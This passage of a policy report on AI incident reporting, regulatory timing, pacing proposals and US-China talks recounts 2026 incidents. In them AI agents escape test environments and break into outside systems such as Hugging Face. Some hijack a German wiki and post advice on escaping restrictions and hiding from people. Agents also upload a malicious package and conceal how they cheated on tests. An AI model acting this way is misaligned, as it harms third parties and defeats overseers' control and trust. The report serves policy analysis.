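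In the EU, the main dispute is whether the AI Act applied at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. Küsters cites this exemption in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* and argues that the reporting duty is linked to market access. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) found it unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes a closed test and affects real systems.

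The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* disagrees with Küsters, arguing that OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol because it was a released product available in Europe. OpenAI had changed Sol's safeguards for the test, which weakens the argument, but Sol was directly involved in the breach. One agent running on it made a Hugging Face server execute code and obtained temporary credentials from it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), also concludes that the breach was reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

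The Alliance's argument depends on the fact that a released model also happened to be involved in the break-in. If only the unreleased model had broken in, Hugging Face would have suffered most of the same damage, but the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

While lawyers still disagreed, the Commission sent information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In the first round of requests, the Commission asked companies, among other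 things, whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. It was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

So the EU used its legal powers to investigate, while California had no mandatory report to follow up. It is harder to credit the EU's reporting duty for the investigation, because OpenAI's public statement might have prompted it anyway.

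### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI was not the first to disclose two earlier cases involving its agents. In one, between May and June, the agents took over DseWiki, a German programming site that they had permission only to read. They made more than 18,000 posts, sharing answers to their tasks and advice on escaping restrictions and hiding from people. Benton (2026) reports in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the Nightingale Collective, a research group, found the posts. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after knowing about it for weeks.

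Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported before or after the researchers put pressure on it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki at all. The named spokesperson's confirmation is better evidence, but the report may still have been late.

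OpenAI may not have been required to file that report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) compares the case with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure and no obvious serious harm to property. California's deception trigger fits the wiki case better than the Hugging Face case, since the agents discussed hiding from people. But OpenAI could still argue that 18,000 posts on a quiet website did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

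The second case concerned RubyGems, a public registry of software. Independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal report. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour and disclosed further cases. Less than a year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents.

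Anthropic disclosed four intrusions between 30 July and 9 September, the first nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. If the models made no such attempt, California's deception trigger does not apply. UK government testers reported a separate case.

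Meta and Google have also confirmed intrusions. CNN covered Meta's in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express covered Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. In October Anthropic disclosed the 20 unrequested visa applications, which it had itself reported to the government. The same announcement included several other unintended actions, among them the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

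Except for California's judgement on Hugging Face, the legal judgements in the table are inferences from the wording of the laws, because nobody has ruled publicly on most of these cases. The similar duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect yet.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Did California require a report? | Did the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion, and OpenAI identified its own agents | No, according to state officials | Disputed. OpenAI notified the AI Office |
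| German wiki | Outside researchers | Arguable, because agents discussed hiding | Doubtful. OpenAI filed a report |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Probably not | Unclear. OpenAI had filed no report by mid-September |
| Anthropic's four intrusions | Anthropic | Probably not | Disputed, because of the testing exemption. Anthropic briefed the Commission on the first cases |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | Probably not | Probably not |
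| Meta's intrusion | Meta confirmed it | Probably not, unless it caused injury | Disputed, because of the testing exemption |
| Google's three intrusions | Google confirmed them | Probably not, unless they caused injury | Disputed, because of the testing exemption |

GovAI notes that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, government testers, AI companies and the companies their agents had breached. None of the incidents first became public through a mandatory report. The rules may still have worked, since officials can learn of incidents from confidential reports. But the only known reports went to the EU, and in the wiki case somebody else found the incident.

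### Seven proposals, tested on these cases

GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI policy, makes seven recommendations for fixing the reporting laws. The cases support some more strongly than others.

1. **Make companies report near misses.** OpenAI had at least two before the breach, on 27 June and 5 July. With a 72-hour deadline, a report on the second would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An official would probably not have acted on it in time. Writing it might have helped more, because somebody would have had to explain to OpenAI's leaders what the agents had been doing.

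2. **Cover training, testing and internal use.** This is the best-supported proposal. The Hugging Face breach and the intrusions at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened during tests. It would also settle the argument over the EU's exemption, and companies would no longer have a reason to stress that the model responsible was unreleased.

3. **Require independent investigations of the most serious cases.** OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. GovAI credits voluntary investigations of this kind with concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions open. A company that hires its own investigators can decide what they look at. This proposal would have mattered even more for RubyGems, where OpenAI and the outside researchers still disagree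 about what the agents tried to do.

4. **Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.** For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's. They found out because OpenAI had kept the stolen passwords and Hugging Face had recorded the address of an OpenAI server. A simple label attached to an agent's traffic would help with careless agents, but one that uses stolen accounts may leave the label behind. Developers would also need a fast way to search their own logs when a victim calls.

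5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** Those preserved files show why this matters. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false police tip, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed what happened.

6. **Try safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.** These cases provide only weak support. California's fines are small and its reports confidential, so fear of the state can hardly explain much silence there. Embarrassment, lawsuits and worried customers probably matter more, and a promise not to fine the company would leave all of these in place.

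7. **Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.** OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after it took the compromised service offline, and agents found another way onto the internet the next day. An outside reviewer might have asked whether the repair dealt with the agents' cooperation as well as the software flaw. Sharing matters because four rival companies had failures of the same general kind within months. Even where EU rules apply, GovAI points out, they don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

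None of these proposals would help much with an incident that nobody notices, and The Next Web points out that neither OpenAI nor the AI Office found the wiki posts. The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem. According to Hennis, it suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model, and the agents had been posting on a public forum.

### What aviation learned from near misses

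Wider reporting of a near miss could have prevented a fatal air crash. In December 1974, a TWA crew misread its instructions and flew into a mountain ridge near Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and barely missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

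The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 with a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an accidental violation, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives more than 100,000 reports a year.

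For Wei and Heim, one of the main choices in designing a reporting system is whether reports go to an agency that regulates or one that only collects information. The FAA's experience suggests that GovAI's safe harbour would work better if someone other than the regulator received the reports. But while hundreds of thousands of pilots can each report their own mistakes, frontier AI has so few developers that removing a company's name may not hide its identity. The protection might work better for individual engineers, who resemble pilots more than their employers do.

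*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other industries to propose combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. The 2026 cases fit this proposal well, because Hugging Face and the researchers who found the wiki posts had useful evidence, but a reporting duty on developers doesn't give either of them a place to send it.

### How many reports are too many

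BSA, which represents software companies, shares the Frontier Model Forum's worry about overload. It told the Commission that if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become noisy and costly.

Data-breach rules have led companies to contact regulators about incidents that don't need reporting, at least at first. In May 2018 the EU's data protection law began requiring companies to report many breaches within 72 hours. That September, James Dipple-Johnstone, then deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator, said it was receiving about 500 calls a week about breaches. In roughly a third, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. Those calls wasted time on both sides, but most calls concerned breaches that might have required a report, and a phone call was an easy way to sort them.

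*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they adopted laws that make companies tell people about leaks of their data. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6% on average. People who get a warning can freeze their credit or change a password. A warning about a rogue agent would help potential victims only if it included what to check.

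The American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure shows how large a reporting system can become. In its 2024 proposal, CISA estimated that the rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, bring in about 210,000 reports by 2033 and cost $2.6 billion, with the government paying nearly half. The definition of a reportable incident has taken years to settle. Congress also protected organisations that report candidly by keeping their reports out of lawsuits.

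Frontier AI has far fewer companies, so any overload would come from the number of events at each. Investigators were already looking into tens of thousands of experiments that had gone wrong, according to the report that MacCarthy and Beier cited. If companies filed 30,000 near-miss reports a year and an official spent one hour on each, the work would take 750 weeks of 40 hours. That would occupy the AI Office's entire 36-person evaluation unit for about 21 weeks, during which it could do no evaluations.

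A near-miss rule therefore needs to limit which incidents require a separate report. A government could require one whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission or takes over an internal one, and ask for periodic totals of everything less serious. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and allowing more time when there is no emergency. Companies may already be doing much of the extra work, because those that signed the Code of Practice have to keep track of near misses. The AI Act does not mention near misses, but Hennis notes that the Code requires signatories to reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable.

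### Incidents that never become public

Opponents of wider reporting duties can point out that the incidents of 2026 became public anyway. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, researchers found the wiki posts, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the visa applications. The companies also revealed far more detail than California's form would have required.

But this argument relies only on the incidents that came out. Each became known because a victim was competent, a researcher was curious or a company was willing to embarrass itself. An agent could break into a small firm with no security staff without anyone ever noticing. Companies also disclosed more incidents when they looked again or decided to say more. OpenAI added cases in September and Anthropic in October, some of them months old.

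Unreported crimes and accidents can rarely be counted, but the FBI was able to count unreported attacks by Hive, a gang that locked organisations' files and demanded ransom. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to Hive's computers and could see whom the gang had attacked. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2023 that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported to law enforcement. The rate for AI incidents could be higher or lower, since an AI developer may not know what its agent did, whereas a ransom victim always knows about the attack.

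A reporting duty would at least let governments estimate how many incidents they are missing. Suppose companies reported 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers independently found ten, and four incidents were on both lists. The companies would have reported 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there would have been about 100. That estimate would probably be too low, because both groups find big incidents more easily. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It requires two lists, and authorities have hardly begun to collect company reports of AI incidents.

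## How much depends on when governments act?

Collecting enough incident reports for such an estimate would take years, and a government could decide to wait for them before writing stricter rules. Waiting would probably make the rules better informed, but some could come too late to work. For example, a government could ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that can help design a pathogen. If the ban takes effect before anyone publishes such a model, it can protect people for as long as developers obey it, but if it takes effect a week after one is published, thousands of people may already have copies.

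### Acting too early and acting too late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse where possible.

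The evidence dilemma, in which a government that waits for proof may act too late, is a harsher version of Collingridge's dilemma. With Collingridge's, a government that acts late can usually still fix the problem, though at great expense, as governments did when they took lead out of petrol. In the worst cases of the evidence dilemma, the government gets proof only when the catastrophe happens.

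AI makes both problems worse because it changes quickly. Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to widespread use, whereas AI capabilities advance in months. They want governments to build the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows which rules it will need. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei's company would have to follow many of the rules he discusses.

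### What waiting costs

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a fully effective rule would cost society $2 billion. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and if it is, it would do $100 billion of harm without the rule.

A government that acts now pays 2 whatever happens. One that waits for proof pays for the rule only if the danger is real, but it also suffers whatever harm arrives before the rule takes effect. If that share of the harm is q, the expected cost of waiting is

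0.1 × (2 + 100q) = 0.2 + 10q.

Waiting has a lower expected loss than acting now only if less than 18% of the harm arrives before the rule does (q < 0.18). That could easily be true of a slow harm, such as a gradual rise in fraud. If the first proof of harm is a single catastrophe, q is close to 1 and waiting has an expected loss of 10.2, about five times that of acting now.

The example favours early action because it assumes that an early rule works perfectly. Suppose instead that a rule written now, on weak evidence, would prevent only half the harm, while a rule written after proof would prevent all the harm still to come. Acting now then has an expected cost of 7, with 2 for the rule and 5 for the harm it fails to prevent. Waiting has a lower expected cost if q is below 0.68. But if the government can replace the early rule with the better one once it has proof, at a further cost of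 2, waiting has a lower expected cost only if q is below 0.40. An early rule is therefore a much better choice if someone has the power to revise it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a more realistic version of this choice, in an economy where many industries decide when to adopt a powerful new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. If the danger turns out to be real, some industries that have adopted the technology can't easily give it up. In the model, adoption should usually start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster.

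Their most surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A technology that improves quickly offers bigger gains, but if it proves dangerous, industries that can't stop using it will also do more damage. Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too fast because they don't bear all of the damage. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the two economists tentatively favoured a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries.

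The result depends on the model's assumption about damage. Because the model covers the use of AI across the economy, it is a better guide to how fast hospitals or banks should adopt AI agents than to whether a developer should train its next model.

By contrast, Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that rules applied after harm has occurred, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. A court examining an actual accident knows more than a regulator who has to imagine one. Liability can also make companies careful before any harm occurs, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause.

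Senator Josh Hawley supported this idea at a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September 2026, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that existing negligence and product liability law might already apply to AI agents. But he wanted them to consider strict liability for injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if nobody can prove it was careless. If courts have to work out the rules case by case, companies may not know for years what they owe. The prospect of paying also has little effect once the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

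### How far AI advances while a rule waits

The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This rate roughly indicates how far the frontier moves during the delays built into actual and proposed rules. The last column shows the effect if progress were twice as fast, as METR found it was at Anthropic.

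| Delay | Where it comes from | Points at 14 a year | Points at 28 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | Longest government access before release under the June executive order | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 55 days | OpenAI's delay in discovering that its agents had attacked another company | 2.1 | 4.2 |
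| 6 months | Longest gap between Anthropic's risk reports | 7 | 14 |
| 18 months | Start of most measures in the draft SAFE AI Act | 21 | 42 |

Legislators could save about half a point by cutting California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and 14 points by starting the main measures of the SAFE AI Act after six months instead of 18. Even that may understate the delay, because a law can be in force for years before it works. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. At the slower rate, the frontier would move 56 points in that time.

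A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. A model could gain five points by getting better at mathematics and be no more dangerous, or gain one point and become able to help a novice make a weapon. The doubled rate is also a high estimate for the whole industry. METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, which includes other developers, would mean about 29 points in 18 months.

An 18-month preparation period may be reasonable, because regulators have to hire evaluators and write standards, and hurried standards may be bad ones. But during those months frontier models can advance well beyond those legislators had in mind, which supports Ball's warning about rules that age poorly.

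### The time defenders have

Some of the harm from a new AI ability comes only when it spreads. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. So when an American model is the first to find a kind of software flaw, defenders may have less than a year before anyone can download a model that does the same.

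Suppose an American developer discovers in January that its new model can find flaws in the software that runs water utilities. It gives the software's makers early access to the model, they release fixes in March, and most utilities install them by June. When a downloadable model with the same ability appears in September, most of the flaws have already been fixed. But a small utility that takes a year to install the fixes will be exposed for six months, until the following March.

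Many useful defences are ordinary. Liu reports that an AI system guided an attacker towards the industrial controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, told the Senate hearing that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" but not necessarily inventing new ways to attack such systems. Gaudette said many small and midsize American utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks, and asked for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks.

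Governments can help defenders use this time well. If officials examine a model for 30 days before its release and confidentially warn the makers of vulnerable software on the second day, the makers gain four weeks to fix it. They gain little if officials tell nobody what they find. For biological threats, the time may be too short whatever officials do, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software.

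A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model immediately, which leaves defenders no time. The gap also doesn't help when the danger comes from the developer's own agents, as it did in the Hugging Face breach. Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists can therefore accept somewhat later rules than someone who worries mainly about loss of control.

### What governments did after the Hugging Face breach

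An accident can make politicians act, at least for a while, on a problem they had put off. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, and the months that followed show how much official action one accident produced.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Official action | Did it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | No, it was still a bill in December |
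| 24 August | 34 | The EU's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Yes |
| 10 September | 51 | News breaks of a Senate investigation of OpenAI | It created no new safety duty |
| 29 September | 70 | The White House signs an accord with six companies | No, it is voluntary |
| 30 September | 71 | A Senate subcommittee holds its hearing on rogue agents | No |
| October | 72–102 | The White House demands incident reports, and three agencies publish guidance | The demand had no statute behind it, and the guidance is voluntary |
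| November | 103–132 | Governor Newsom proposes emergency powers to shut down AI systems in California | No, it is a proposal |
| 3 December | 135 | Senator Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act | No, it is a bill |

Congress reacted quickly. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) covered the first bill two days after OpenAI's announcement. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Hawley had begun investigating OpenAI because Americans "deserve to know the details of what went on" (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*), and senators from both parties sent the company questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). *How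 Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) urged Congress to look into systemic failures with regulation in mind.

The hearing produced useful facts, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that about 700 agents had helped compromise Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide how they cheated on their tests. But by early December, more than four months after the disclosure, Congress had passed none of the bills.

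The only new action that bound developers came from the EU, and it used powers that were due to begin on 2 August anyway. European legislators had passed the AI Act in 2024, so the AI Office did not have to ask for authority after the breach. It already had evaluators and a list of companies to contact, whereas Congress first had to decide who should be in charge.

A weak measure can also reduce the pressure for a strong one. Basu reports that Amodei called the White House accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it showed that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A legislator who agreed with Sacks had less reason to support a bill in October than before the accord.

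The breach probably does not explain everything in the table. The administration had already become more cautious in the spring because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. In January 2025, by contrast, Trump had ordered officials to end all of the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Early rules that a president makes alone may therefore be gone by the time they matter.

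Rules written soon after an accident also tend to address that kind of accident. A kill switch and containment rules would help in another Hugging Face breach but would do little about a released model that helps someone make a weapon. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that many agent incidents may never become public. If so, politicians are responding to the failures that happen to become public, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

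### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident caused the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

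Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. But Anthropic's research continues, so its staff can still find better algorithms and improve existing models. Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The median estimate was that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. At 14 points a year, two to three days is about a tenth of a point.

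The project has also modelled stronger measures, including a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model for research on future models. Amodei suggests that the law initially require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later |
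| 14-day waiting period for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |
| A 15% cap on computing power for improving capabilities, from January 2027 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about a year later |

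The last estimate comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The paper proposes that companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the rest of the power go to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean think even a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use that time to set up a more lasting system.

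Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got broadly similar results for the waiting periods: a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their results are not independent evidence that the model is right. Lifland describes these estimates as highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than any of the companies has offered.

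The estimates also leave out what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. If it makes its weights much harder to steal, the delay may have been worthwhile even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Outsiders can't easily check this. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. An evaluator working inside the company could answer that question.

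The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the common fear that a company's shares will fall immediately if it slows down.

### Pausing now or later

Some people want governments to stop frontier development, at least temporarily, instead of slowing it. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American development would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Lifland expects that learning to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

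Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so slowing down isn't enough. Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait, which would add up to only 84 days over six more generations of models, an assumption Häggström considers optimistic.

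Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, a year's delay would mean many more such deaths.

In that September essay, Amodei also explains why a pause can come too early. When people called for one in 2023, he asked what researchers would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out attacks, so studying their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, an extra year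 might help even more in 2028, when the models researchers can study will be closer to the dangerous ones.

Governments have other reasons to save a pause for later. A full stop of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of an American lead of six to 12 months. If chip factories kept running during a long pause, developers could train much larger models as soon as it ended and recover part of the lost time. If a government halted AI development because of a danger that never appeared, voters might refuse to support a second halt when it was needed.

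All of these arguments assume that somebody will recognise the right moment, and Häggström uses his comparison to challenge that assumption. Tests can miss dangerous abilities, and companies may keep their best models internal. If governments can't tell how close the danger is, they could lose far more by pausing too late than the time and money they would lose by pausing too early.

A government can at least prepare to pause without deciding when. In the summer of 2026, employees of frontier companies signed an open letter calling for the ability to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's statement supporting the letter and calling for "tools to deliberately pace the frontier". His *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how a debate over whether even such preparation was sensible became more urgent as details of the Hugging Face breach emerged.

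The most useful tool would be a way to check that companies have really paused. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Larsen and Dean's audits of computing power would provide a second check. Both take time to set up, so a government that plans to pause later has to start setting them up now.

### How forecasts change the answer

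In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). By November its own forecasts suggested there was very little time to arrange such a delay. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed progress. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

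Other forecasts differ by years. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Amodei worried in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

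Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, its main measures would not start until July 2028. That would be too late if the AI Futures Project or Christiano is right, and too late for the swarm that Amodei fears. By Hobbhahn's estimate, it might be a couple of months early. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will change society as slowly as electricity did, legislators have time to find out which rules work.

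The new forecasts deserve some caution. Many of the forecasters were responding to the same evidence, METR's report on Anthropic, so their moving in the same direction is weaker support than it seems. A forecast that changes by years within a few months could also change again. But a government that starts a law in 18 months is assuming that this is soon enough, even if it ignores the forecasts.

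The earlier example shows how the speed of progress can change the best policy. Suppose again that the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that its harm would be spread evenly over ten years, starting when the proof arrives. If the government then needs 18 months to put its rule into effect, 15% of the harm occurs first, and waiting is slightly better than acting now. If AI progresses twice as fast and the same harm is spread over five years, 30% of it occurs first, and acting now is better. Now suppose the government could cut the 18 months to three by spending 0.2 in advance on hiring evaluators and drafting procedures.

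| When the harm arrives | Expected cost of acting now | Waiting, unprepared | Waiting, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 2 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| Evenly over five years | 2 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| All at once, before any rule | 2 | 10.2 | 10.4 |

With these invented numbers, preparing is the best choice at either speed if the harm is gradual, so a government can start preparing without knowing which forecaster is right. But if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe, preparation helps only if the government is willing to act before it has proof.

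## What stands in the way of cooperation across borders?

Before a government stops its own companies, it will want to know whether rival countries are stopping theirs. This matters most between the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable models. The two governments first held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. They resumed the talks in September 2026 and agreed to warn each other about incidents. Neither has publicly agreed to limit what its companies build.

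### What the two governments agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September, days before Xi visited Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue was in place and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry counted this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

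After Xi's visit, each government published its own account. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's wording. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Bessent gave more detail.

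| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Detailed agenda | Testing before release, human control and alerts, according to Bessent | None in the public summary |

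The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. The lack of an agenda matters more than the difference in terms, because if American officials come to exchange testing methods and the Chinese delegation has agreed only to a general discussion, they could hold several rounds of talks without comparing a single test.

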